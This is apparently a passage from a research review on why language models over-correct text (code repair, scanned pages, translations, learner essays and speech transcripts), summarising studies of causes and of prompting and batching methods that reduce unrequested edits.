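A fix that passed the tests received a reward of 0.1 minus its excess, and a failed fix received −0.2. A passing fix therefore scored lower than a failed one if its excess was above 0.3.

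| Method | Success on familiar bugs | Success on new kinds of bug | Excess on new kinds of bug | General coding score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 93.2% | 45.8% | −0.008 | 17.7% |
| Fine-tuning on its own smallest fixes | 78.2% | 78.0% | 0.107 | 25.7% |
| DPO | 75.2% | 78.7% | 0.092 | 28.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.2% | 78.2% | 0.050 | 33.2% |

Supervised fine-tuning worked best on familiar bugs, but its success rate halved on new kinds, which suggests that the model had mostly learned to reverse particular changes. Its very low level of excess editing on new bugs is misleading because the measure includes only successful fixes. The model's general coding score also fell by nearly half, from 32.6% before training. The model trained with reinforcement learning made small edits on both kinds of bug without this loss.

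Training also led to smaller edits on real bugs in Java, another programming language. The 4B model's average edit shrank from 51.9 tokens to 35.3, while its success rate stayed about the same (7.4% before training and 7.0% after). Because the model succeeded so rarely, this is modest evidence that the training would help with everyday repairs.

Reinforcement learning can also make over-editing worse if the reward depends only on whether the program works. In *QiMeng-PRepair*, Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained the 7B version of Qwen2.5-Coder to repair Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. Rewarding correctness alone raised the success rate from 57.4% to 68.4%, but the share of attempts that both worked and changed no more than the reference fix fell from 36.7% to 8.5%.

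The PRepair method trains a model to repair bugs that it has planted in working programs. Once enough of its attempts at a program succeed, the reward starts to favour successful attempts with smaller edits. After training, the model's success rate was 68.7%, and 68.1% of attempts were both correct and no larger than the reference fix. In this experiment, rewarding small edits did not reduce the number of successful repairs.

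Supervised training can also put more weight on copying. *PAFT* (Yang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) lined up buggy programs with their corrected versions to find the tokens that appeared in both. During training, mistakes on these tokens counted twice as much as mistakes on others. On real Java bugs, the extra weight raised DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B's success rate from 8.3% to 10.1% and cut its average edit from 111 characters to 81. Quadrupling the weight gave worse results than doubling it on both measures, probably because the model learned to copy at the expense of fixing.

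PAFT might be easier to adapt to transcripts than PRepair, because it needs only pairs of faulty and corrected texts. PRepair needs an automatic way to check whether each new attempt is correct, such as the tests used for code.

### Corruption that is not correction

A model can also damage a document through errors that are not attempted corrections. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measures how much of a document survives a long series of editing tasks. Its benchmark, DELEGATE-52, was released in April 2026 and covers 52 kinds of work, such as accounting, recipes, subtitles and music notation.

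Every task came with an instruction to undo it. For example, a model split a charity's accounts into separate files by type of expense and then merged them back into one file in date order. A perfect editor would end up with the original accounts, so the researchers needed no human corrections for comparison. They ran ten round trips in a row, or 20 edits, and used a separate scoring program for each kind of document.

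The three best models of the 19 tested were Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, in their early 2026 versions. After 20 edits they scored 80.9%, 73.1% and 71.5%, an average loss of about 25%, compared with about 50% across all 19 models. The scores are weighted, so a 25% loss does not mean that exactly a quarter of the words were wrong. In a recipe, for instance, the ingredient list counts for 40% of the score.

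About 80% of the total loss came from sudden drops, in which a model lost ten points or more in a single round trip, often right after completing one almost perfectly. Weaker models mainly deleted content, while the best ones mainly introduced errors into it. The exception was Python programs, which 17 of the 19 models preserved with little or no loss. Giving four of the models basic tools for reading and writing files and running code made their results slightly worse, although a better-designed system might have helped.

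This differs from over-correction because the tasks required extensive changes, and the errors may not have been attempts to improve the document. A model that loses a payment while merging accounts has probably failed at the task. Telling it to make fewer changes would not prevent that mistake, and the damaged document may be no more polished than the original. The benchmark does not separate accidental errors from unrequested improvements, so the 25% is not a rate of over-correction.

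The results still matter for transcripts because a model that reproduces a whole passage has many chances to copy it wrongly. For a transcript that is corrected once, the more relevant figure is the loss after the first round trip, which was between 3% and 6% for the three best models. After one round trip, GPT-5.4 scored 97.3% on documents of about 1,000 tokens but 90.1% on those of about 10,000. An hour of conversation is often around 9,000 words, or somewhat more than 10,000 tokens, so it may be safer to correct a long interview in sections. However, simple correction could do much less damage, because fixing misheard words is easier than splitting and merging accounts.

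### Where the comparison with speech breaks down

In each of these fields, the usual measure of success can hide needless edits. Code passes its tests despite 60 extra lines, and a translation's score can improve even when an editor changes almost every passage. Word error rate has the same weakness for transcripts. However, three differences make it risky to apply findings from these fields directly to transcripts.

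First, the right amount of editing is less certain for speech than for code or scans. A bug planted in code has a known minimal fix, and a faithful copy of an old newspaper keeps the printed words. But a transcript may need to keep every "um" or remove them all, depending on the convention. A model trained to make the smallest possible edit would suit a verbatim transcript but might edit a non-verbatim one too little.

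Errors in scanned text are also often easier to find than errors in speech transcripts. A misread letter can turn "the" into "tbe", which is not a word, so a model can tell where to edit. Speech recognisers more often produce a real word that fits the sentence, which makes it harder for a text-only model to tell which words are wrong and which to leave alone. This may be one reason models did so well on noisy scans without the image.

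The third difference is whether anyone can check the edit. Code has tests, although the large rewrites show that they can miss changes in what a program does. A translator can consult the original, and a person or an image-reading model correcting a scan can look at the page. A model that receives only the text of a transcript can't check it against the recording, which is how Gemini could turn "loss of hair" into "loss of hearing".

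## Why do models change more than they were asked to?

A model may change correct wording for at least five reasons. It may give too much weight to what people usually write, make copying mistakes as it writes the text out again, or have learned in training that polished prose earns higher ratings. It may also be unable to tell which words are wrong, or the request may not have said what to leave alone. Several of these reasons could apply to the same edit.

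### A preference for likely text

A language model learns to predict text, so it usually gives common wording a higher probability than rare wording. The noisy-channel model, which engineers have long used for speech recognition and spelling correction, describes how this can lead to a wrong edit. It treats the source text S as a possibly garbled copy of what the speaker said. For each candidate text T, it multiplies the probability that T would come out as S by the probability that someone would say T in the first place. It then picks the candidate with the highest product:

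chosen text = the T that maximises P(S | T) × P(T)

Suppose a sheep farmer says "I bought a tup in October" (a tup is a ram), and the recogniser transcribes it correctly. The editor assigns "pup" 200 times the probability of "tup" in this sentence, based on ordinary English. It also estimates that the recogniser writes "tup" 90% of the time when a speaker says "tup", and 1% of the time when a speaker says "pup".

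| What the farmer might have said | Relative P(T) | P(S \| T) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| tup | 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| pup | 200 | 0.01 | 2.00 |

The editor changes the correct word, "tup", to "pup". The formula would give the best guess if its probabilities were right, but the figure of 200 comes from general English rather than from interviews with sheep farmers. If "pup" were only 10 times as likely, its product would be 0.10 and the editor would keep "tup". A recording would also help by providing stronger evidence of what the farmer said.

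The formula describes a trade-off rather than how language models work inside, since they do not calculate the two probabilities separately. It still makes testable predictions. A model should tend to replace an unlikely word with a likely one that resembles it, and should leave the word alone if no likely word resembles it.

In July 2026, Lee, Ak and colleagues tested this in *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* with FaithC4, a benchmark of 1,455 single-page documents in English, Chinese and Korean. They altered about 5% of the characters on each page by scrambling the letters inside words, swapping letters for lookalikes, or replacing whole words with random letters. Fifteen systems then read the pages as images. The print was clear and the correct output was the altered text, so a system that restored the normal spelling had overridden what was on the page.

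Two traditional character-recognition programs, which don't use a large language model, misread fewer than 1% of the scrambled English words, and none of their mistakes restored the normal spelling. Qwen3.5-4B, a small general-purpose model, misread about 3% of the words, and 27% of those mistakes restored the normal spelling. The specialised document-reading model olmOCR-2 misread about 5%, and 59% of its mistakes did so. The two models therefore restored only about 0.8% and 2.8% of all the scrambled words. The 27% and 59% are shares of the misread words, although the paper's text describes them as shares of all the scrambled words.

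Lee and colleagues think that systems with stronger expectations about language rewrite more, but they did not measure those expectations separately. A capable language model can read unlikely text faithfully. Gemini 3 Flash, a general-purpose model, made no mistakes that restored the normal spelling. Within two families of Qwen models, the extra errors that the alterations caused did not rise steadily with size.

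To find out where the restorations came from, Lee and colleagues examined Qwen3-VL-4B, which processes its input through 36 successive layers. They highlighted one word on each of 500 English pages, asked the model to read it, and compared the model's internal activity with its activity for the unaltered page. The two were almost identical up to layer 12, then became less similar. By the last layer, the similarity was 0.60 for scrambled words, 0.47 for lookalikes and 0.32 for random letters, where 1 means identical.

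The model restored 4.9% of the scrambled words, 6.0% of the lookalikes and none of the random strings, as the noisy-channel account would predict. Of the 20 scrambled words it restored, 19 were in the quarter that had changed its activity least. In some layers it gave the scrambled words about twice as much attention as the originals, so the restorations were not simply a failure to detect the alterations. But the similarity in activity may be a result of the restoration rather than its cause. The last layer largely determines the next word, so if the model is about to output "problem" for both versions of a page, its activity will be similar for that reason alone.

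Lee and colleagues also tried a prompt that warned of typos and told the model to transcribe everything exactly as it appeared. On two small models, this cut the extra errors caused by the alterations by roughly 30% to 50%. It also raised the error rate on clean pages, from 0.29% to 0.66% for Qwen3-VL-4B and from 0.25% to 0.34% for Qwen3.5-4B. The total error rate on altered pages, which reflects both effects, fell by only about 10% to 26%.

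*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes an older experiment that used text instead of images. After seeing examples of other sentences repeated exactly, a model had to repeat a sentence containing a small slip, such as "prios" for "priors". The researchers checked whether the model gave the higher probability to the slip or to the corrected word. Small models usually chose the slip, which was the right answer, while larger ones chose the correction more often. This fits the idea that larger models learn stronger expectations about text. However, the trend partly reversed at the largest sizes in some series, and all the models are from 2023 or earlier.

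Translation provides another kind of evidence. In *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?*, Tan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had models revise their own translations of literary texts, then measured the probability DeepSeek-V3 assigned to its drafts and revisions. When the model was not given the original, it scored the text as about 4% more probable per token after one round of sentence-by-sentence revision, and about 6% after four. When it was given the original, it assigned the revisions a lower probability than the drafts. The drafts already consisted of the model's most probable choices given the original, so almost any change would have lowered this score, whether or not it made the translation less accurate.

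The noisy-channel account predicts that models will change unlikely words more readily than likely ones. One FaithC4 result is some evidence against this. When other words on the page were scrambled, Qwen3-VL-4B's error rate on the unaltered words rose from 0.40% to 2.93%. Lee and colleagues suspect that these errors and the restorations share a mechanism, but a preference for likely text should have kept ordinary words unchanged.

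### Writing the whole text again

A human editor can correct one word and leave the rest untouched, but a model that returns the whole text has to reproduce every word. Even a 0.1% chance of altering each word would produce an average of nine changes in a 9,000-word interview.

*When Copying Is Hard* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested how well three open models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, could reproduce passages from contracts, scientific articles and code, as well as strings of random characters. On average, the models produced an exact copy 52% of the time. Some failures came from stopping too early or too late, which is less relevant to correcting a whole transcript. In others, the model wrote a wrong token partway through, such as "Ipv" for "IPv" in a random key.

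At each step, a model scores every possible next token. In correct copies, the token from the original usually scored far above the alternatives. When a model made an error in the middle of a passage, the original token had typically scored just below another one. A small program that adjusted the scores in such close cases raised the success rate to 70%, and removing the adjustment eliminated most of the gain. Copying errors may be connected to the tendency to produce likely text, because an unusual word probably outscores the alternatives by less, so a small disturbance is more likely to cause the model to replace it.

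Further training on the copying tasks raised the average success rate to 91%, so a model can learn to avoid most of the errors it might make when writing a text out again.

Some copying errors have nothing to do with likely wording. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) reports tests of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro on artificial strings, some made of only two symbols. All three models failed on many strings, and their accuracy on longer ones often fell well below 50%. The more exactly a string repeated itself, the more often they failed. Wen and colleagues argue that a model finds its place by matching what it has just written to an earlier stretch of text, so repetition leaves it with several possible places. Verbatim transcripts also contain repetitions, but "we was, we was" is much shorter than a pattern that repeats for 1,000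 tokens, so this problem may be rare in ordinary interviews.

The translation study suggests that writing everything out again is not the main reason for heavy editing. Tan and colleagues had models revise their drafts either sentence by sentence or in passages of about 2,000 words. Both methods required the models to write out the whole text again, but in the first round GPT-4o changed 17.7% of the tokens by sentence and 1.2% by passage. Most of the nine models showed a large difference of this kind, though GPT-5.2 changed more than a quarter of the tokens either way. Asking models to revise each sentence separately may lead them to edit more. So although dividing a long interview into sections could reduce copying errors, very short sections might lead to more fluency edits.

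If a model made just as many unwanted changes when it returned only a list of edits, regenerating the text could not be the cause. Laban and colleagues came close to testing this when they gave models file tools, but the models tended to write new files instead of making targeted changes, so the result is weak evidence either way.

### Training that favours polished prose

Instruction tuning explains a change from "told" to "informed that" more plausibly than a general preference for common words does, because "told" is the more common word. In instruction tuning, companies train a base model on example answers and usually also on people's ratings of the model's own answers. If the examples or ratings favour polished prose, the model may learn to polish whatever it receives.

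In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) compared base and tuned versions of Llama 3. They gave the models about 500 words from each of thousands of texts, including podcast transcripts, news and fiction, and had them write 500 more in the same style. They compared each continuation with what the human author wrote or said next.

The base models used most grammatical features at close to human rates. The tuned models and GPT-4o wrote denser prose with more nouns, even when the text they were continuing was informal speech. They used nouns formed from other words, such as "consumption", 1.5 to 2 times as often as people did, and "-ing" clauses, such as "leaning on his agility", two to five times as often. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 was no closer to human style than the 8-billion one, so these differences are more likely to come from tuning than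 from size.

*Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) also found that a base model, a version of Llama 3.1, matched human style best overall. The setting for output randomness mattered as well as tuning. A version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that simply continued text matched human style very well at one setting and very badly at another.

Both studies measured new writing, not edits, and a model that writes dense prose of its own might still preserve a speaker's words when correcting a transcript. McKenzie and colleagues' task, which asked models to repeat a sentence containing a slip, is closer to editing. The tendency to fix the slip grew more strongly with size in two series of models trained using human ratings. This is surprising, since that training was supposed to make them better at following instructions. The comparison is not entirely fair, because one of the two series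 was designed for input formatted as a conversation and did not receive it that way.

The role of human ratings is less certain. Companies often train a reward model to predict which answers people will prefer, then train the language model to earn high scores from it. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that reward models can favour superficial features, and that their choices conflicted with those of most human raters in 39.4% of its tests. A language model could therefore learn a style that most readers do not prefer. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) found that reward models were about four percentage points less accurate at predicting preferences between texts in African American English than between texts in mainstream English. Neither result concerns editing, so the link between human ratings and over-correction is still a guess.

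For code, Ke and colleagues' experiment is direct evidence that the reward affects the size of edits. For prose, if a base model given a few examples of correction made as many fluency edits as its tuned version, that would be strong evidence against tuning as the cause.

### Not knowing which words are wrong

An editor who cannot tell which words are wrong will either miss errors or change some correct words. Sometimes the text does not show which wording is right, as when both "loss of hair" and "loss of hearing" would fit. In other cases, the model may have useful information about where the errors are but fail to use it.

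Tan and colleagues tested whether models concentrate their edits on the words they are least sure of. They recorded the probability that DeepSeek-V3 gave each word of its draft translation, then checked which words it changed. Across 43,631 words in seven language pairs, the words it changed had almost the same probabilities as the words it kept. On average, the chance that a randomly chosen changed word had a lower probability than a randomly chosen kept word (the AUC) was 0.503, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Individual language pairs ranged from 0.485 to 0.518.

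The model's confidence therefore did not guide its edits, but the edits could still have been in the right places, because a model can assign a high probability to a wrong word or split the probability between two good ones. In a more direct comparison, DeepSeek-V3 listed 1,921 errors in its drafts before revising them, while a separate judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, found 643. Only about 4% of DeepSeek-V3's entries matched one of the judge's in type, severity and position. The judge may also have made mistakes, and errors in literary translation are partly a matter of taste. Even so, listing three times as many errors as the judge could easily lead to needless edits.

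Human ratings also suggest that revision improved the translations' style more than their accuracy. When professional translators scored DeepSeek-V3's translations out of 100, revision raised the score for style and terminology by 6.6 points and lowered the score for accuracy by 0.6. In a smaller side-by-side comparison, however, translators preferred the revision's accuracy in 50% of cases and the draft's in 16%, so revision probably did correct some errors.

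Other work suggests that models can identify errors better than a single edited text shows. Goto, Sakai and Watanabe (2026), in *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction*, had one model correct the same text several times and kept only the edits that most versions shared. This reduced over-correction, which suggests that needless edits vary more between attempts than necessary ones do.

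A model can still over-correct after finding the error. GPT-5.4, for example, added 60 lines when fixing a one-line bug. Marking the wrong words in a transcript in advance would be a useful test. If the model still changed just as many of the other words, the reason could not be that it didn't know where the errors were.

### A request that leaves the standard open

The instruction "Correct this transcript" does not specify a transcription convention, so a model may apply a different standard from the one the user had in mind. Some measured over-correction reflects this difference in standards. *Does Correction Remain A Problem For Large Language Models?* (2023) found that many of GPT-3.5 Turbo's over-corrections changed the expression or structure of a sentence but left it grammatical. In a Chinese spelling test, many of the supposed over-corrections went beyond spelling to address poor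 grammar or phrasing that was already in the test sentences.

Clearer requests reduced unwanted edits in FaithC4, and also when Zhu and colleagues asked models to preserve the original code. This supports the explanation that unclear requests are part of the cause.

But it cannot be the whole explanation, because at least half of the extra errors in FaithC4 remained. McKenzie and colleagues told models to repeat the input, which also leaves very little room for interpretation. People agreed with the intended answer on every example they checked, yet the larger models often corrected the slip.

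### Which explanations have the most support?

The evidence is strongest for two explanations, the models' preference for likely text and unclear requests. Researchers tested each by changing only the words on the page or only the instruction, and the models' behaviour changed in the expected direction. The evidence on unclear requests is also closest to ordinary use, although the FaithC4 results come from two small models reading images.

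Experiments also confirm that models make copying errors and that tuned models write in a denser style than base models. How much either contributes to over-correction in transcripts is still conjecture. Copying errors may contribute little when the edits consistently make the text more formal, since random errors would not all change it in the same direction. Tuning could explain that pattern better, but the only comparison of tuned and base models that resembles editing is the repetition task from 2023.

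The idea that models over-correct because they cannot find the errors has the weakest support. Tan and colleagues' results are consistent with it, but they asked their models to improve a translation. A model given that request might rewrite a sentence for style even if it had correctly identified every word as accurate.

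## Is it enough to tell the model to change as little as possible?

If vague requests cause some over-correction, clearer ones should reduce it. Researchers have tested this most closely on essays by people learning English. With the best prompts, a general-purpose model now corrects these essays almost as well as one trained specially for the task, although strict prompts usually make models miss more errors. Researchers have compared prompts far less often on speech transcripts, and models have damaged correct transcripts even under strict instructions.

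### ChatGPT in 2023

*ChatGPT or Grammarly?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested ChatGPT on 100 sentences from the CoNLL-2014 essays. It compared ChatGPT with Grammarly, a commercial writing assistant, and GECToR, a research system that labels each word with the edit it needs instead of rewriting the sentence. Two annotators counted the faults in 20 of the corrected sentences.

| System | Errors missed | Errors changed wrongly | Over-corrections |
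|---|---|---|---|
| GECToR | 13 | 4 | 0 |
| Grammarly | 14 | 0 | 1 |
| ChatGPT | 3 | 3 | 30 |

ChatGPT found most of the errors but also made changes such as replacing "chances" with "opportunities". The prompt contained only a request for grammatical error correction, with no instruction to limit other changes. The annotators counted any change beyond those in the reference as an over-correction, so their count probably includes some reasonable alternatives.

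In *Is ChatGPT a Highly Fluent Grammatical Error Correction System?*, Fang, Yang and colleagues (2023) told the model to keep the original sentence structure as far as possible. Three postgraduate students rated 150 corrected sentences from four systems. ChatGPT's were the most fluent and had the fewest missed errors, but despite this instruction it over-corrected the most, whether the sentences were short, medium or long.

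On a second set of essays, from the BEA-2019 competition, ChatGPT had 70.5% recall but only 32.1% precision. Precision was 34.6% with one worked example in the prompt and 32.4% with five. Neither the instruction nor the examples did much to reduce the 2023 model's over-correction.

### Rules, examples and a list of errors

Karpo and Chernodub (2026), in *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections*, published in September 2026, tested much newer models. These were GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, a cheaper model from each of the same companies, and the small open model Qwen3-8B. They tried several prompts on 4,384 development sentences from BEA-2019, giving the models one sentence at a time:

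- The plain request asked for all grammar and spelling errors to be fixed, and for a copy of the sentence if it had none.
- The minimal-edit rule asked for the smallest possible edit to fix each error, and banned paraphrases, stylistic changes and improvements to fluency.
- The worked examples were eight learner sentences with their corrections, two of which needed no change.
- The error list named ERRANT's 25 types of edit, each with a short illustration.

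The table shows the results for Claude Opus 4.6. The last column, calculated from precision and recall, is the number of edits the model would make that do not match the annotator's for every 1,000 edits the annotator made.

| Prompt | Precision | Recall | F0.5 | Unmatched edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 57.6% | 51.1% | 56.2 | 376 |
| Minimal-edit rule | 70.2% | 30.7% | 55.8 | 131 |
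| Rule and error list | 67.9% | 33.9% | 56.6 | 160 |
| Rule and examples | 66.1% | 40.6% | 58.8 | 208 |
| Rule, examples and list | 66.5% | 41.3% | 59.3 | 208 |

With the minimal-edit rule, Claude made about two-thirds fewer unmatched edits but also about 40% fewer correct ones, so its F0.5 was almost unchanged. The rule raised F0.5 by 1.1 to 10.9 points for the other six models. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, rose from 50.4 to 54.2, though its recall fell from 53.8% to 31.9%.

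The rule seems to make models correct fewer real errors as well as change less good text. This may be because a model can't reliably tell the two apart, or because it applies a different standard for "clear" errors than the annotators do.

Worked examples restored some of the lost recall for six of the seven models. For Claude Opus 4.6, they also added 77 unmatched edits for every 1,000 needed edits. The examples may be part of the reason, because they came from the annotators' corrections, and some go beyond a minimal edit. One changes "a chance to survive" to "the chance to survive", and another changes "faster" to "rapid". A model that follows these examples closely will make similar changes.

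When Karpo and Chernodub added the error list to the rule and examples, F0.5 rose for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro but fell for the other five models. They suggest that only the strongest models treat the list as a limit on what they may change. That limit is fairly loose, since the list includes poor choices of noun, verb and adjective, as well as an "other" type for errors that need some paraphrasing.

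The best prompt therefore depends on the user's aim. The longest of these prompts is best for getting the highest F0.5 from Claude Opus 4.6, but the minimal-edit rule by itself is best for getting it to leave correct text alone. Even F0.5 can rise when a model makes more edits, if enough of them are right.

### Correcting many sentences at once

Karpo and Chernodub also tried batching, putting many sentences into one request. They numbered the sentences and had the model return a separate correction for each. They did this to save time and money, but found that it also made most models edit less. The table compares requests of one sentence with requests of 120, using the prompt with the rule, examples and list.

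| Model | Sentences left untouched | Precision | Recall | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 43.8% to 80.7% | 55.1% to 65.9% | 32.8% to 11.4% | 48.5 to 33.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33.8% to 50.5% | 59.0% to 64.9% | 52.5% to 37.8% | 57.5 to 56.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.3% to 47.0% | 57.6% to 65.7% | 48.4% to 38.4% | 55.5 to 57.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.3% to 51.3% | 66.5% to 69.0% | 41.3% to 38.7% | 59.3 to 59.6 |
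| GPT-4.1-mini | 31.7% to 49.2% | 55.1% to 63.8% | 44.2% to 37.4% | 52.5 to 55.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44.6% to 48.0% | 62.7% to 64.4% | 36.5% to 40.7% | 54.8 to 57.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 32.2% to 34.8% | 54.7% to 53.4% | 53.1% to 53.3% | 54.4 to 53.4 |

Leaving more sentences untouched helps only if those sentences were already correct. With 120 sentences per request, Qwen3-8B mostly stopped editing and found only about one in nine of the errors that annotators had marked. For the three largest models, 15 sentences per request worked best or tied for best, raising F0.5 by one or two points over one sentence at a time.

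The paper describes the effect as general, but its figures show two exceptions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash changed slightly more words in total when given 120 sentences at once than when given one, and heavily rewrote a slightly larger share of sentences. Anyone using batching to reduce over-correction would have to check that it works on their model.

Karpo and Chernodub conjecture that the cause is attention dilution. When a model processes a token, it gives weights to the other tokens available to it, and these weights must add up to one, so more text in the request means less weight for each token on average. On this account, a model given a single sentence has enough attention left for style, while a model given many can respond only to the most obvious errors. They did not test this, which they say would require controlled experiments on open models.

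Other explanations are possible. For example, a model that has just returned several sentences unchanged might be more likely to return the next one unchanged too. Adding unrelated text that needs no correction would help to separate the two explanations, because if this one is right, dilution with unrelated text should also reduce the edits.

In the translation experiment by Tan and colleagues, most models changed far less when they revised long passages than when they revised single sentences, which is consistent with the batching result. But those passages were continuous text, whereas Karpo and Chernodub used shuffled, unconnected sentences. Neither experiment shows what happens with the turns of a conversation.

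### Tuning the prompt to the model

The last step was to tune the prompt for particular models. Claude Opus 4.6 did most of the tuning, with guidance from a researcher. It identified the types of error a model handled worst on the development essays, read some examples, and proposed one change to the prompt. It kept the change only if F0.5 rose and results for the targeted type of error changed in the predicted direction. It tried about a hundred prompts for each of the three cheaper commercial models and about a hundred for Qwen3-8B.

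The tuned prompts for Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4.1-mini dropped the list of 25 error types, while those for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3-8B kept it. The Gemini prompt instead lists what to fix and what to leave alone. It allows only a few punctuation changes and includes the warning "Every unnecessary edit is a mistake." With 15 sentences per request, it raised Gemini's precision from 55.8% to 65.5% but lowered its recall from 53.1% to 42.4%.

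Some of the added rules call for more edits. The prompt for Claude, for instance, includes rules to add a missing comma after an opening phrase such as "In my experience" and to split "I was tired, I went home" into two sentences. These rules improve the score because the annotators usually made the same changes. Part of the gain from tuning comes from learning the annotators' standard rather than from making fewer edits, which is useful if the user shares that standard.

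Karpo and Chernodub then ran the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro with the Gemini prompt on the BEA-2019 test essays, giving it 15 sentences at a time. The table shows how its score improved over the plain request. Every model scored much higher on these essays than on the development essays, so these figures can't be compared with those above.

| Prompt for Gemini 3.1 Pro | Precision | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|
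| Plain request, one sentence at a time | 53.3% | 56.5 |
| Rule, examples and list, 15 at a time | 74.1% | 72.9 |
| Tuned prompt, 15 at a time | 82.3% | 78.3 |

The exact final score was 78.32. The best single fine-tuned model, from *Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction* (2025), scored 78.70 with almost identical precision. Karpo and Chernodub ran each set-up only once, so the difference of 0.38 means little. For minimal edits to learner essays, a good prompt can now do about as well as fine-tuning.

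The abstract features the error list prominently among the methods behind this result, but the winning prompt does not include it. The prompt contains a short description of the allowed edits, a ban on several common kinds of unwanted edit, and a few examples chosen to illustrate its rules.

### What the better scores cost

A precision of 82.3% and an F0.5 of 78.32 imply a recall of about 66%, so Gemini 3.1 Pro still missed around a third of the errors. A teacher may accept this because a wrong correction can mislead a student, but a writer who wants a clean final draft may not.

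A prompt tuned for one model can work badly on another. With the Gemini prompt, Qwen3-8B's recall on the development essays fell to 6.8%, and its F0.5 was 23.6, compared with 48.5 for the untuned prompt at the same batch size. The commercial models were less affected, and in seven of nine cases a prompt tuned for another model still beat the untuned one. Anyone who changes models should therefore retest the prompt, particularly when moving to a small open model. Goto and colleagues report that majority voting over several corrections gives stable results across ten different prompts, which would make the exact wording less important.

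On the CoNLL-2014 essays, tuning slightly lowered F0.5 for three of the seven models (GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6), so some of the rules learned from one set of essays may be specific to its annotators. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 67.1 on the CoNLL-2014 essays, against 70.3 for the best fine-tuned model.

The models may also have seen some of this material in training. The CoNLL-2014 essays and their corrections are public, as are the BEA-2019 training and development sets. The BEA-2019 test corrections are not public, so a model is less likely to have memorised them, but it could still have learned the annotators' habits from the public sets.

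The scores could also understate how well the models perform. Labib, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of LLMs for Grammatical Error Correction*, examined 1,730 corrections by a fine-tuned GPT-4o that differed from the reference. Two language models judged each one, and two people settled the disagreements. These judges preferred GPT-4o's version in 35.6% of cases and the reference in 26.2%, and rated the two as equally good in the rest. Rozovskaya and Roth (2026), in *Toward Robust Evaluation for Multilingual Grammatical Error Correction*, found that GPT-4 beat older systems in almost all the languages they tested once they scored each output against the closest valid correction.

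Labib and colleagues asked which correction was better, and a judge may well prefer a needless edit that reads more smoothly, so their result does not show that three-quarters of the unmatched edits were necessary. It is good evidence that GPT-4o's edits produced acceptable English, but weaker evidence that GPT-4o changed only what it had to.

### Do strict instructions work on transcripts?

Strict instructions have not been enough so far to stop models from adding errors to transcripts. Kudryavtsev and colleagues told Gemini 2.5 Flash to edit its own draft transcripts cautiously, but without the audio it still introduced errors into many drafts that had none. They did not test a looser prompt under the same conditions, so the model might have added more errors without the instruction.

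The control condition suggests that prompt wording can matter a great deal. When Gemini transcribed the medical recordings a second time from the audio alone, with a prompt to work "more carefully", its word error rate (WER) was 15.1%, compared with 17.7% for its first draft. Only the prompt was different, though this tested transcription rather than correction.

*Aligning ASR Evaluation with Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) asked GPT-4 to "Make minimal changes" to 1,441 transcripts and to avoid unnecessary rephrasing, but it still sometimes invented content and made a transcript worse. *SpeechMapper* (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B correct transcripts of audiobooks and asked it only to repeat them. Its word error rate was just 0.1%, but in nine cases it corrected the text or continued it, for example by completing a biblical passage. This suggests that even a small model can copy most short transcripts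 when it has no errors to look for, and that much of the risk comes from asking it to edit.

In *ASR-EC Benchmark*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested three prompts for correcting Chinese transcripts, using three open models of 6 to 7 billion parameters. One prompt was a plain request, one included three worked examples, and one told the model to look for errors first and return the transcript unchanged if it found none. They concluded that prompting was ineffective. On one test set, the plain request raised the character error rate from 12.4% to 24.1% with ChatGLM3 and to 33.1% with Baichuan2. These models are small and old, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

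Worked examples have helped some models but not others. On the Frisian recordings from Common Voice, Hao and colleagues found that three examples lowered Qwen3-8B's WER from 14.4% to 13.8%, and ten lowered it to 13.9%. All three rates are worse than the 13.5% of the unedited transcripts. A survey, *Non-Intrusive Automatic Speech Recognition Refinement* (2025), cites another case where ten examples in the prompt raised the error rate. It also reports consistent gains from *Evolutionary Prompt Design for LLM-Based Post-ASR Error Correction* (2024), which started with five hand-written prompts and used a program to vary and select them.

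Yang and colleagues provide the most useful comparison of prompts on transcripts. They had MiniMax-M3 correct transcripts with no examples, with five examples, and with the file of rules that the model had written from its own mistakes. The table gives the WER for each prompt on six of their sets (July 2026).

| Recordings | Unedited | No examples | Five examples | Written rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
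| Audiobooks, clean | 1.8% | 2.4% | 2.5% | 1.9% |
| Audiobooks, harder | 3.7% | 4.1% | 4.0% | 3.6% |
| TED talks | 4.1% | 4.4% | 4.3% | 4.2% |
| Business news | 4.9% | 5.8% | 4.7% | 4.3% |
| Air-travel queries | 7.9% | 6.3% | 5.2% | 4.9% |
| Interviews in African American English | 25.6% | 25.1% | 25.9% | 25.3% |

The examples helped most on business news and air-travel queries, where they could show the model the format for numbers and names in the reference transcripts. They barely helped on the audiobooks. The written rules worked better than the examples on most of these sets. They nearly eliminated the harm from correction on the clean audiobooks and TED talks, though the uncorrected transcripts were still slightly more accurate.

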